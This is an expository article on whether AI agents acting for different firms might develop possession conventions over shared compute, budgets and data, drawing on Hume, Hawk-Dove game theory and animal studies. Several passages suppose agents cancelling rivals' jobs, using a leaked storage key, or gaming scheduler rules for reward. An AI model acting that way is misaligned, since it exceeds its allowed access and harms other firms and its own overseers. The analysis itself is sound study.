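# Property-like conventions and resource rights among AI agents

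## What it means for an AI agent to hold a resource

An AI agent is a software system that pursues goals over many steps and can use tools, accounts or money. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation that set it to work. Much of what an agent needs is scarce, such as processor time, a spending budget, a place in a queue or access to a website. When agents with different principals want the same thing, there has to be a way to decide which one gets it. The operator of a shared system can write a rule into the software, and a court can apply the law. People have also long settled such matters without either, by leaving alone what someone else already has. It is an open question whether AI agents would form similar property-like habits, and whether their principals would welcome it.

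The question is practical because agents now spend money. The trade publication PYMNTS reported in *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) that an agent can put groceries in a cart and pay for them, while the retailer decides whether to let the agent in. PYMNTS also described agents' growing use of cryptocurrency to buy digital services in *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto's Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026). In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) worry that the agents of well-resourced users could take all of a scarce item, such as appointment slots, and suggest that platforms could respond with caps or priority queues. Their worry is about the future, since they also argue that no full society of agents exists yet.

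### Three firms and a cluster

Suppose a drug developer, a delivery company and an animated-film studio jointly rent a cluster of 96 AI chips from a data-centre operator. Each firm has an agent on the cluster with a monthly budget, a folder of files and a login account. A scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, starts any job an agent submits as long as enough chips are idle. On most nights there are enough chips for everyone's jobs, but there are too few in the week before a film deadline.

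It matters that the agents work for different firms. If one firm ran a planning agent, a coding agent and a reviewing agent on a single project, the three would have different jobs but, as Lee and colleagues point out, no separate objectives that could conflict. They would need a work plan but little resembling property.

The drug firm's agent could "hold" 32 of the chips in any of three senses. It might have technical control, where a password, cryptographic key or scheduler setting lets its jobs run on those chips and keeps other jobs off. The other agents might leave those chips alone by convention. Or a court might enforce the claim, which is legal ownership or something close to it, such as a lease. Everyday speech rarely distinguishes these senses because they nearly always coincide for something like a coat, but on a computer network an agent can easily have one without the others.

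Possession in the most basic sense is actual control of a resource, whether or not anyone else accepts a claim to it. For example, if a film studio's agent finds a delivery firm's storage key in an error log, it can open, copy and delete the firm's files, even though no other agent or court would treat the files as the studio's. Cryptocurrency works much the same way at the technical level, since anyone who has the private key, even a thief, can spend the coins.

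A convention can also exist without a lock or a law to enforce it. For months the drug firm's agent has run its jobs on chips 1 to 32. The scheduler doesn't reserve them and the rental contract doesn't mention them. Either of the other agents could start a job there in the minutes between drug simulations, but neither does. *Property as Emergent Order* (Crawford, 2022) gives a human example, in which a cinema patron drapes her coat over a seat and goes to the snack bar, and the other patrons treat the seat as hers. She has no legal property right in the seat, and someone who took it while she was away would do her no legal wrong.

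Legal ownership can survive after an owner loses control of a resource and others stop respecting its claim. The film studio owns the copyright in its unreleased footage. If an administrator mistakenly locks the studio's agent out of its own folder and the other two agents copy the footage, the studio has lost control and nobody is respecting its claim, but it still owns the copyright and can sue.

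A property right, broadly, is a claim to use, exclude others from or transfer a resource that others generally respect or an authority enforces. A claim to the drug firm's habitual chips can qualify without any law if others respect it, and the studio's copyright qualifies because the law enforces it, regardless of habit. The holder is the party whose claim others respect, which may be the agent, its principal or some legal entity. Whether an agent could itself be a holder in law is a separate dispute. Legal writers often use "possession" to mean more than control. For Smith (2014), in *The Elements of Possession*, it already includes a duty on other people to respect the possessor's choices. Smith then adds legal possession and ownership as further layers, with ownership claims the more durable. He calls possession "a cheap way to get us most of what we want from ownership", most useful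 where the stakes are low and the situation keeps recurring, as tends to be the case with minutes on a chip.

In a study of fishers, *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, Schlager and Ostrom (1992) call rights that users enforce among themselves *de facto* and rights with formal legal recognition *de jure*. As long as nobody challenges them, the two guide behaviour equally well. For example, Maine owns its lobster grounds and licenses people to fish them, but lobstermen in many harbours kept outsiders off water they considered their own by cutting the ropes on intruders' traps. Lobstermen on defended grounds earned an average of $22,929 a year, compared with $16,449 on undefended ones, though the sample was only 27.

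The fishers of Valença, Brazil, had an arrangement that eventually failed. After violent quarrels over tangled gear and the best spots, they divided their estuary by type of equipment and drew lots for the order in which to use each spot, which worked for decades. Then the government arranged bank loans for nylon nets. The established fishers didn't qualify, but wealthier people nearby did, and they sent in hired men who had never fished before. People got shot, the rules collapsed, and everyone eventually abandoned the overfished estuary. A similar shock could disrupt the three agents' habits on the cluster if a fourth firm arrived with a large budget and an agent that had no history there.

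### The entitlements inside a property right

Even a secure right usually has several parts, and lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) lists four typical parts of a title to a tangible thing: a liberty to use it, a right to exclusive possession, a power to license others to use it, and a power to transfer the title. The legal scholar A. M. Honoré counted eleven "incidents" of ownership, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* sets out in full. They include the rights to manage the thing, take the income from it, and use it up, as well as protection from expropriation. One incident is a burden on the owner, because creditors can seize what a debtor owns.

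Some theorists object that the bundle picture hides a simpler relation between a person and a thing. That dispute matters less for agents, because software permissions already come in separate pieces. The drug firm's agent may be able to run jobs on its chips but not block other jobs, or to block them but not lend an idle hour to the delivery firm's agent. If it can lend the hour, it may still have no claim to the fee, which goes to the drug firm. An agent will almost always lack an immunity, the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's term for protection against somebody else changing one's entitlements. The drug firm, for example, can revoke its agent's access with one command.

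Schlager and Ostrom's vocabulary helps to classify such an agent. They distinguish the rights to enter a resource, take something from it, manage its use, decide who else may enter, and sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion. An "authorized user" has only the first two rights, a "claimant" has the first three, a "proprietor" has the first four, and an "owner" has all five.

Most agents today would be authorized users. If the three agents could agree on queueing rules that the scheduler then followed, they would be claimants. Tradable chip credits wouldn't make them owners. Alaskan salmon fishers can sell their permits but remain authorized users because they can't change the fishery's rules. Schlager and Ostrom warn that authorized users, having had no part in designing the rules, are less likely to accept them and may treat enforcement as a game to win. An agent rewarded only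 for finished jobs has the same incentive to get around the rules, but whether it would do so depends on how its developers trained it.

Money is the clearest example of the split between using a resource and owning it. Agents need permissioned sources of funds, not money of their own, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026). An agent with this kind of access can spend up to a limit for approved purposes, and the money belongs to its principal until it is paid out.

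### Which resources are scarce, and which have doors

Resources also differ in how fully anyone can hold them. Economists ask whether a resource is rival, meaning one party's use leaves less for others, and whether it is excludable, meaning a holder can keep others out. For the cluster's resources, the answers are roughly as follows.

| Resource | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can a holder keep others out? |
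|---|---|---|
| Compute (time on chips) | Yes | Yes, through the scheduler |
| Money | Yes | Yes, while keys and passwords stay secret |
| Bandwidth | Only when the link is busy | Partly; the operator has to meter or block traffic |
| Data | No, though a secret may lose its value once others know it | Only until a copy gets out |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | No, though running the model takes chips | Only until a copy gets out |
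| Accounts | The login itself, no; its spending limit, request quota and reputation, yes | Yes, while the password stays secret |

*The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) emphasises that whether a good is rival or excludable is a matter of degree and depends on technology and institutions. For example, a shared network link is close to open access, a situation in which nobody can be kept from using a resource, until the operator installs a meter. The link is then much more like chip time. Rules built for chips may suit data and weights badly, because a holder can lose exclusive control of a file and still have the file.

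### Hume's rowers

The idea that property could begin as a habit, with no ruler to impose it, goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he starts by asking which goods people can lose. Nobody can take another person's peace of mind, and a thief who damages somebody's body gains no use of it. External possessions are different, because others can take them undamaged and there are too few to go round. Chip time and budgets belong in this class. Model weights partly belong in it too, because although they are the nearest thing a software agent has to a body, a thief can run them.

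Hume's remedy is a convention to leave each person in stable possession of what they have. He describes it as "a general sense of common interest", in which I leave your goods alone provided you leave mine, and each of us can see that the other is doing so. He insists that it isn't a promise, since promises depend on conventions. Two men rowing a boat keep time in this way without having promised anything. The rule grows slowly, as people repeatedly experience the trouble that comes from breaking it.

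Hume also thought property would have no point if people cared for strangers as much as for themselves, or if goods were plentiful enough. His examples of plentiful goods are air and water. On a quiet night the cluster has chips to spare, so the agents have no reason to care which chips are whose.

The three agents can settle who holds a chip by checking the same log to see who was already running there. If each chip instead went to whichever agent could make the best use of it, each could argue that its own job is the urgent one. Hume raised a similar objection to assigning property by suitability. He agreed that it would be better if everyone had what suited them, but argued that a rule so open to dispute could never keep the peace, because a thing may suit several people at once and they are biased judges.

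More than two centuries later, the philosopher David Lewis used game theory to make the idea exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition. A regularity in a recurring situation is a convention when everyone follows it and expects everyone else to follow it. They must have roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes, and each must prefer that everyone conform if all but one do. Some other regularity could also have served in the same way. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right is the standard example.

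Lewis's conventions are a special case of Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing only its own choice. A situation can have several equilibria, and one may be worse for everybody than another.

Respect for possession fits Lewis's definition badly, as the economist Robert Sugden noticed. A driver who keeps right wants all other drivers to keep right. But the delivery firm's agent, which stays off chips 1 to 32 and defends its own, would do better if the other agents gave way everywhere, even on the chips they hold. It follows the rule because it would lose more in a clash than the chips are worth. Theorists model this kind of conflict with the Hawk-Dove game. Both cases fit a looser definition, in which a convention is a regularity that each party prefers to follow as long as the others do, and another regularity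 could have served instead. Sugden analysed conventions as evolutionarily stable strategies, which no rare alternative can displace once they are common. This approach is useful for software because one can ask whether a habit is stable without first deciding what an agent knows or believes.

A convention may not appear even if it would be useful. According to *A Defense of Humean Property Theory* (Lindsay, 2021), mutual respect for possessions and a free-for-all could both be stable. In a free-for-all, an agent that leaves chips alone just goes without them. Other rules might also take hold, such as taking turns or drawing lots, as the Valença fishers did. So one question is which rules would arise among agents with different principals, and which of those rules would work.

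It is also unclear who benefits from a property convention. A Humean convention starts by ratifying people's existing holdings, "whether they came about by means fair or foul", in Lindsay's words. Hume believed that everyone gains from the resulting peace, but Crawford doubts this because some people might have done better without the rule. Hume's property holders also kept things for themselves and their families, whereas an agent on the cluster holds its chips for a firm, which may or may not benefit from its agent's bargains.

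## Possession as a rule for avoiding conflict

In the Hawk-Dove game, two equally matched parties want a resource that only one of them can have. Each decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to fight for it (play Hawk) or to back off if the other fights (play Dove). The resource is worth V. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning V or losing C, so each can expect (V − C)/2. If a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves don't fight, and each is equally likely to get the resource, so each can expect V/2.

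Suppose a slot on the three firms' cluster is worth 6 to either of two agents, and the loser of a fight loses 10 in ruined work. If all agents were Doves, they would average 3 each, but a single Hawk among them would get 6 every time, so Hawks would spread. If all were Hawks, they would average −2, and a Dove would do better with 0. The population settles where both do equally well, with a share of Hawks equal to V/C (6/10, or 60%). A Hawk then gets −2 in 60% of its meetings and 6 in the rest, while a Dove gets 0 and 3, so both average 1.2. Fights break out in 36% of meetings and, on average across all meetings, destroy more than half of the value at stake.

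Now suppose that one agent already has the slot when the other arrives, and that each agent is the holder half the time. An agent can then base its behaviour on its role. A Bourgeois agent fights when it holds the slot and gives way when the other does, and an anti-Bourgeois agent does the reverse. The table gives the expected payoffs of a lone agent when everyone else plays Bourgeois.

| Strategy of the lone agent | When it holds the slot | When the other agent holds it | Average |
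|---|---|---|---|
| Bourgeois | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Hawk | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| Dove | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Anti-Bourgeois | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |

A population of Bourgeois agents does as well as a population of Doves, and a Hawk can't exploit it. No rare alternative strategy does as well, so Bourgeois is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

This depends on V being less than C. A Hawk behaves differently from a Bourgeois agent only when the other agent holds the slot. The Hawk then fights a holder that fights back and expects (V − C)/2, while the Bourgeois agent gives way and gets 0. If the slot were worth 12 instead of 6, each of these fights would bring the Hawk 1 on average. Including the times it holds the slot itself, the Hawk would average 6.5 against the Bourgeois agents' 6, and respect for possession would break down. How often an agent holds the slot matters much less. Yee (2018), in *Ownership and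 Trade from Evolutionary Games*, finds that respect for possession is stable as long as each party has some chance of being the owner, however small, because even an agent that rarely holds anything loses by attacking holders that will fight back.

### Why possession, of all things?

The holder in this example is no stronger than the newcomer and doesn't need the slot more. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) call the difference between two such contestants an uncorrelated asymmetry, because it affects neither the payoffs nor the likely outcome of a fight. Their example is the difference between the "discoverer" of a resource and a "latecomer". They concede that probably no real difference is entirely of this kind. But they argue that if even an irrelevant difference can settle a contest, the actual differences between owners and intruders could too, even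 when they look too small to matter.

Many other differences between the agents could also settle who gets the slot. For example, the agents could give it to whichever has the even job number. The theory so far doesn't explain why they would use possession rather than job numbers.

Salience is the usual explanation for how people settle on one convention rather than another. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can coordinate without communicating if one option stands out to all of them. For example, two strangers who have to find each other in New York might both think of Grand Central Station at noon. Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, asks why British drivers nearly always keep left. Collins (2013), summarizing the article in *Spontaneous order*, explains that game theory alone can't predict whether two approaching drivers will both go left, both go right or each pick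 a side at random. Sugden, like Schelling, argues that salience helps to decide the outcome. Krier (2008), in *The Evolution of Property Rights*, distinguishes such convergence from cooperation, in which people work together towards a shared purpose.

"First to hold it" is prominent because it depends on a single fact that both parties can usually see for themselves. It also normally picks out exactly one party. Smith likewise bases his account of possession on theories of salience. Courts have valued this visibility too. Yee cites *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case in which a hunter was pursuing a fox when another man killed it and took it away. The court ruled against the hunter because pursuit alone didn't give others clear enough notice. He would have had to gain physical control of the fox or mortally wound it.

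### The opposite rule is just as stable

The main objection is that the same arithmetic supports the reverse rule. If everyone plays anti-Bourgeois, holders always leave and newcomers always take over, so nobody fights and everyone averages 3. A lone Bourgeois agent in this population gets 0.5, and a lone Hawk gets 2. So anti-Bourgeois is an ESS whenever Bourgeois is. But the model must be missing something, because animals that systematically drive owners out without a fight are extremely rare, and *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which possession led people to coordinate only on the Bourgeois rule.

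One possible reason the convention favours holders is that they usually have a bit more to lose. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed contests of endurance in which the resource is worth more to the owner. The rule that the owner persists and the reverse rule can both be stable once established. But in a population that starts out ignoring this difference in value, the "common-sense" strategy of persisting when one has more to gain can spread when rare, while the "paradoxical" reverse can't. This explanation is plausible for computing, since an agent halfway through a job has more to lose than one that hasn't started. It also means that possession is not a purely arbitrary cue.

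Another reply is that anti-Bourgeois agents would never get anything done, because each new holder would soon have to leave. Yee attributes their disadvantage to what they lose by relocating. Suppose that each time the slot changes hands, the newcomer loses 1 loading its data and the departing agent loses 1 saving its work. Anti-Bourgeois agents would then average 2 instead of 3. But a lone Bourgeois agent would still end up fighting newcomers and would get less than 0.5, so the rule would remain stable even though relocating makes everyone worse off.

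This reply is stronger when the same individuals meet repeatedly. *Bourgeois versus anti-Bourgeois* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt, 2014) models two individuals who have a fixed chance of meeting again after each round. If that chance and the cost of fighting are both high enough, given the costs of taking over and giving up ownership, Bourgeois is the only stable convention. Otherwise, anti-Bourgeois can persist even though ownership keeps changing.

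Owners and intruders may also be unsure which of them is the owner, for instance because the owner has been away. In *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014) modelled intruders that sometimes believe they are the owners. This widened the range of conditions under which Bourgeois is stable in a single meeting. It also helped Bourgeois to evolve in repeated meetings, where earlier models had needed to assume that owners are more likely to win fights. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues still thought that such mistakes don't fully explain why anti-Bourgeois behaviour is so rare.

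### When fighting changes what there is to fight over

All these models treat V and C as fixed. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, argue that this is inconsistent. If fights are common, a territory is worth less, because its owner will soon have to defend it again. If fights kill many of the animals looking for a territory, the survivors have fewer competitors and lose less by waiting for a vacancy.

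In their model only territory owners breed, at a rate of one offspring per unit of time. The young become "floaters", which get a territory either by finding an empty one or by taking one from its owner. When the two meet, the owner fights with probability x and the floater with probability y, and the loser of a fight dies with probability d. If s is the number of occupied territories a floater visits per unit of time, and μ_T and μ_F are the rates at which owners and floaters die of other causes, the number of floaters per territory settles at

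n = (1 − μ_T) / (μ_F + s·x·y·d)

For instance, suppose both background death rates are 0.5, each floater visits 10 territories per unit of time, and half of all losers die. There is then one floater per territory if nobody fights, but only one for every eleven territories if everybody does. So the more aggressive floaters are, the more an individual floater gains by waiting. Owners have no such reason to hold back, since a territory that attracts fewer challengers is more worth defending.

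Kokko and colleagues found four possible equilibria.

| Equilibrium | Owners | Floaters | What favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full respect | Always fight | Never challenge | Owners often die of other causes; fights are dangerous |
| Partial respect | Always fight | Sometimes challenge | Challenges get rarer as fights get more dangerous, owners die sooner and floaters find territories faster |
| No respect | Always fight | Always challenge | Floaters die young, owners live long, territories are hard to find and fights are fairly safe |
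| Paradoxical | Always leave | Always challenge | Owners often die of other causes, floaters live long, territories are easy to find and fights are dangerous |

A world in which nobody ever fights is never stable. Floaters, the individuals without a territory, don't respect ownership when they are "desperadoes" with little time and few chances. In the paradoxical case, where owners give way to intruders, an owner can leave without losing much because life as a floater is nearly as good.

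The feedback doesn't get rid of the paradoxical rule, which is stable whenever full or partial respect is, and can be stable when neither is. Which one a population reaches therefore depends on where it starts. Kokko and colleagues considered no respect the most realistic starting point, and followed evolution from there under 1,000 random combinations of death rates, search rates and dangers of fighting. The population stayed at no respect in 398 cases, reached full or partial respect in 592, and reached the paradoxical rule in only 10. In those 10 cases, the owners' background death rate was on average 44 times that of floaters.

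In the model, respect for owners appeared even when all the animals were equally strong. When some were stronger than others, strong fighters accumulated among the owners, and in one example floaters challenged in about 23% of encounters instead of 40%.

Only part of this carries over to software. An agent that loses a fight over a chip can usually try again a minute later, so fighting wouldn't reduce the number of competitors unless losers ran out of budget. But vacancies matter in much the same way. If most jobs on the cluster are short, slots open often and an agent loses little by waiting. The studio's agent is closer to a desperado in the week before its film deadline, because it has more to lose by waiting.

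### Learners who choose whom to meet

In the models above, the parties can't choose whom they meet. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018) simulates populations of 20 to 2,000 reinforcement learners that can. In each round, every learner visited one other, and host and visitor each played Hawk or Dove. A learner chose each action with probability proportional to its numerical weight, and the resulting payoff raised that weight. Each learner kept separate weights for hosting and visiting, so it could learn to behave differently in the two roles. Another set of weights determined how likely it was to visit each of the others.

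When the learners visited each other at random and the payoffs were the same for hosts and visitors, the populations split evenly between Bourgeois and anti-Bourgeois. When they could learn whom to visit, most populations ended up anti-Bourgeois, with hosts giving way to visitors. This often happened even when the payoffs moderately favoured the Bourgeois rule.

The process often starts with a host that happens to give way a few times. Visitors do well there, so they come back more often and learn to be aggressive when visiting. Fighting them lowers the host's payoff, so it learns to keep giving way. When this host visits another host that yields, it too learns to be aggressive when visiting. It is now playing anti-Bourgeois, and the rest of the population soon learns the rule.

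The result matters here because the learners are simple programs that have no beliefs about one another. It also depends on a major condition, which Foley and colleagues acknowledge, that a host that gives way isn't evicted or can easily find another place. They say that severe scarcity could change the outcome, and they take the prevalence of territories in nature as a sign that holding one is valuable in itself. Their learners were also evenly matched. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) examines the case where some individuals are sure to win any fight.

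Rory Smead and Patrick Forber describe a dilemma in *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022). Respect for ownership would be a genuine convention when the stakes are low, but it rarely evolves under those conditions. It evolves readily when the stakes are high, but then it is no longer a mere convention, because someone who can't live without what they own could hardly follow the alternative rule, "owners always leave."

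This fits better with Kokko's results than it may seem to, because in both models a lot depends on how much a holder loses by leaving. Kokko and colleagues showed that respect for possession can arise without differences in strength, but in their model an animal without a territory can't breed at all. Smead and Forber also argue that conventional ownership can have non-conventional origins. This might happen, for instance, if a habit of leaving other people's things alone forms where it matters a great deal and then spreads to cases where a different rule would have worked equally well.

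### Adding trade

When agents respect possession, a slot stays with whoever got there first, even if another agent needs it more. Yee therefore adds a "Trader", which behaves like a Bourgeois agent unless it meets another Trader. When two Traders meet, the holder sells if the other values the resource more, at a price between their two valuations. Suppose a slot is worth 8 to one agent and 4 to the other, and each is equally likely to hold it. Bourgeois agents would average 3 each per meeting, while Traders would average 4 because the slot always ends up with the agent that values it at 8.

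When fighting does enough damage, Trader is the only stable pure strategy in Yee's game, and when it does little, Hawk is. At levels in between, either can become established and persist. Yee suggests that animals rarely trade with strangers because they have no money or other way of keeping accounts, a limit that wouldn't apply to agents with budgets. But Yee tested Traders only against Hawks, Doves and Bourgeois players, so the model doesn't show that trade would emerge in a population where newcomers are used to taking over resources without giving anything in return.

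### Two agents and one chip slot

Suppose the delivery firm's agent and the film studio's agent both want the last free slot on the cluster. If the scheduler refuses the second job, the software enforces possession and there is no contest to model. A convention matters only if each agent can interfere with the other, say by cancelling its jobs, and if that interference does harm. An agent that loses nothing by trying to grab an occupied slot has no reason to hold back, and C would be close to zero.

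The clearest sign of possession is a running job, which both agents can see in the scheduler's log. A place in the queue is more like the hunter's pursuit of the fox, since it shows an intention to use the slot but no control over it. Habitual use is an even weaker sign, because a newly arrived agent that found the drug firm's usual chips idle between simulations couldn't know that anyone regarded them as taken. A reservation with an expiry time would fix that, provided all the agents treat it as a claim. If one agent counts from when a job was submitted and another from when it started, each could conclude that it was first.

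Even with a clear marker, the agents might not settle on respecting the holder. If jobs are short and easy to move, and many nearby chips are idle, conditions are close to those in which Foley's learners turned anti-Bourgeois. Other agents could repeatedly target the chips of an agent that gave way too readily. By contrast, an agent running a ten-hour simulation that can't be paused would lose far more by leaving than a newcomer would gain.

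The holder also has to be willing to fight, and Hawk-Dove makes this look easier than it is because both sides decide at once. On the cluster, the studio's agent might cancel a delivery job and start its own before the delivery agent can react. Fighting back would then leave the delivery agent worse off than letting the slot go. Berger and De Silva (2021), in *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, model this sequence and find that a threat to retaliate isn't credible in a single meeting. A reputation for retaliating can make it credible, depending on how much challengers can find out. If challengers can learn, with a little effort, what a defender did the last time someone took from it, respect for possession often evolves. If they can see how often it has fought over a long history, respect breaks down. Defenders then fight just often enough to count as tough, and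 once they all fight equally often, checking their records is no longer worthwhile. Challengers stop checking, so defenders have no reason to keep up a reputation. If the result applied to software, a complete public history of each agent's disputes could do more harm than a brief one.

A settled convention can hide this kind of weakness. Parker and Rubenstein point out in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that both Bourgeois and its reverse are stable only if the fight held in reserve is damaging enough, yet that fight normally never happens in a population that follows either rule. An update could make the delivery firm's agent unwilling to defend its slots, and nobody would notice until another agent tried to take one.

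The rule has a more immediate problem when records disagree. Suppose the scheduler's log shows that the studio's agent got the slot first, while a second server with a slow clock shows that the delivery agent did. If each agent trusts a different log, both will fight because each believes it is the holder. Maynard Smith and Parker predicted that fights would return when information about roles is imperfect, and Yee describes an experiment in which two butterflies, each led to regard the same hilltop as its own, injured each other in an unusually long contest. With V = 6 and C = 10, if both agents believe they are the holder in a fraction q of meetings, Bourgeois agents average 3 − 5q. At q = 36% that is 1.2, no better than having no roles. Such mistakes lower the average payoff for everyone who follows the Bourgeois rule, but Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues found that they can also make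 the rule more stable.

The agents would lose less if both gave way when the logs conflicted than if both claimed the slot. They would then behave like two Doves and could draw lots for it, but they would need a method both accept. Otherwise, the slot might go unused while each waits for the other.

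## Evidence that animals and people respect possession

The models show that respect for possession can be stable, but not that any real creature follows the rule. The best-known test involved the speckled wood butterfly, which the zoologist Nick Davies studied in Wytham Woods near Oxford in the summer of 1976. Males wait for females in patches of sunlight on the forest floor. When another male flew into an occupied patch, the two circled each other for a few seconds, and then the intruder left.

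In *Revisiting Davies 1978*, an interview by Sridhar (2018), Davies says he next caught the owner of a patch in a net, waited for a male from the treetops to settle in the patch, and released the original owner. The newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a minute or two and the original owner had held the patch for hours. Davies had expected the original owner to win. To check that time in the net hadn't weakened the owners, he released some onto empty patches, which they quickly took back. In about five cases, he slipped a second male into an occupied patch unnoticed, so that both butterflies were in the position of an owner. These pairs fought much harder. In extracts from an article on Econlib, the economist Herbert Gintis says their contests lasted ten times as long as usual.

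The butterflies seemed to settle contests by who was there first, much as people settle disputes with a coin toss. This looked like the uncorrelated asymmetry that Maynard Smith and Parker had described two years before Davies published.

### Why the resident wins

Later biologists looked for a real difference between residents and intruders. One candidate was temperature, since a male basking in a sunny patch warms up and a male in a net may cool down. Davies hadn't considered this because the males in the treetops were in the sun too. Kemp and Wiklund experimented on two populations of the species in *Residency effects in animal contests* (2004) and rejected both temperature and arbitrary residency as explanations. Their results suggest that the more aggressive males accumulate in the patches and that winning makes them more likely to win again.

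Motivation also affects who wins. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, describe an experiment in a large outdoor cage, where a male that had recently met females near a patch persisted longer and was more likely to win. They also cite field observations that contradict Davies's result. When an owner left its patch for a while and another male moved in, the original owner usually won it back.

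A sunny patch is worth having. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) let females choose between a resident and a non-resident male in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, and residents got about twice as many matings. But Davies found that patches fell vacant so often that most males eventually got one. He now thinks that intruders left quickly because a patch wasn't worth a big fight, and that he accepted the idea of an arbitrary rule too readily.

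The butterflies may not even have been fighting. According to *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies*, a male may chase another as a possible mate, and the "winner" may be the one that loses interest last. This could explain why speckled woods marked with red beat those marked with green in another study, if males find red less attractive and stop chasing red-marked butterflies sooner. Davies marked his butterflies in several colours and never checked whether colour affected the results, though it is hard to see how it could have made the newcomer win every time.

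Kokko and colleagues defend a role for convention, pointing out that an owner who is stronger than an intruder can still benefit from a habit of leaving owners alone. Most field studies can't detect such a habit because they record who wins fights, whereas respect for possession mainly shows up as fights that never start. One study of cichlid fish left out the 95% of encounters in which the intruder simply retreated. This defence doesn't apply to the butterflies in Kemp and Wiklund's trials, where contests always began at once. Kokko and colleagues interpret this as no respect for ownership, combined with stronger owners.

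In other species, possession seems to matter partly because it changes the place's value to the possessor. Krebs, in *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, removed pairs of birds from their territories and released them after other pairs had moved in. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to defeat the former residents. A bird can get to know its territory, whereas a butterfly has little to learn about a patch of sunlight that moves across the forest floor all day.

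Rank can also override possession. In a study of hamadryas baboons that Gintis reports, experimenters gave a can of food to a low-ranking animal and let a dominant one into the cage five minutes later. Males never took the can from other males. But dominant males took it from females two-thirds of the time, and dominant females took it from lower-ranking females half the time, mostly when the gap in rank was large.

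### Valuing a thing because one has it

People often value a thing more once they own it, a tendency called the endowment effect. The economist Jack Knetsch gave some people a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered to let them trade one for the other. About 90% of each group kept what they had, while a third group, who could choose either item, split about evenly between the two.

Gintis (2007), in *The Evolution of Private Property*, argues that property can be respected without law. He gives the example of a pair of sparrows that spent days building a nest in his garden. The nest would be just as useful to another pair. If both pairs were equally strong and valued it equally, intruders would have an even chance of winning it, and building a nest would hardly be worthwhile. Gintis proposes that losing a possession hurts more than gaining the same thing pleases, so the builders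 will fight harder than the intruders, who do better to leave them alone. This attachment may be useful because it deters thieves, even if it looks irrational when someone refuses to swap a mug.

Eswaran and Neary (2011), in *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Origin of Property Rights*, show how such an attachment could evolve. A possessor and a challenger spend efforts e₁ and e₂ on a contest, and the possessor keeps a share

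s₁ = βe₁ / (βe₁ + e₂)

where β is at least 1 and measures how much easier it is to hold a thing than to take it. Each party's reproductive success is the logarithm of what it consumes, minus its effort. But each acts as if consumption were worth v times as much, and evolution adjusts v separately for possessors and challengers.

If possession gives no advantage (β = 1), both values of v settle at 2/3, below 1, because a party that cares a little less spends less effort, which leads its rival to spend less too. As β increases, the possessor's v rises towards 1 and the challenger's falls towards 1/2. At β = 3.2, for example, they are 0.75 and 0.6, and the possessor keeps two-thirds of the resource. Most of this share comes directly from the advantage of possession, since a possessor with the same v as its challenger would still keep 64%. A possessor that also had to work to produce the resource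 comes to value it more than a challenger does, even if β = 1.

The model depends on some strong assumptions. Each party must be able to see how much the other cares, because hidden feelings would have no strategic use. Eswaran and Neary justify this assumption by arguing that anger and fear are hard to hide. The model also assumes that the contestants divide the resource. If the winner instead takes all of a resource that nobody had to produce, the model has no equilibrium values of v once possession gives an advantage.

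Eswaran and Neary nevertheless conclude that property is more than a convention. They argue that breaking a mere convention wouldn't provoke the anger that theft does, and that the sense of ownership is innate and universal.

### The Hadza

Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, tested whether the endowment effect is universal among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. Some Hadza camps are near a village that tourists visit, while others are so remote that finding them can take days. The experimenters gave 91 adults one of two packets of biscuits and offered to exchange it for the other, then did the same with two lighters. Since they assigned the items at random, people with no special attachment to what they had would swap about half the time.

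People swapped 53% of the time in the remote camps but only 25% of the time in the camps near the village. The gap remained when the experimenters assigned the item by tossing a coin in front of people and didn't let them hold it before they chose. Migration is unlikely to explain the gap, because almost everyone with a strong attachment to possessions would have had to move towards the village, and few social ties link the camps on opposite sides of the lake.

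Life near the village seems to have produced the endowment effect, or life in the remote camps suppresses it. Apicella and colleagues can't tell whether trade is responsible, because the Hadza near the village also encountered new goods and watched how tourists behaved. Trading experience can also weaken the effect, since an earlier study found none among veteran sports card dealers.

The result counts against the idea that humans have a fixed attachment to their own possessions, but less clearly against the idea that they respect other people's possession. A person may happily swap one lighter for another and still object if somebody takes theirs. The Hadza own knives, bows and clothes, although someone with two knives can expect others to demand one.

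### Earned tokens and patches of food

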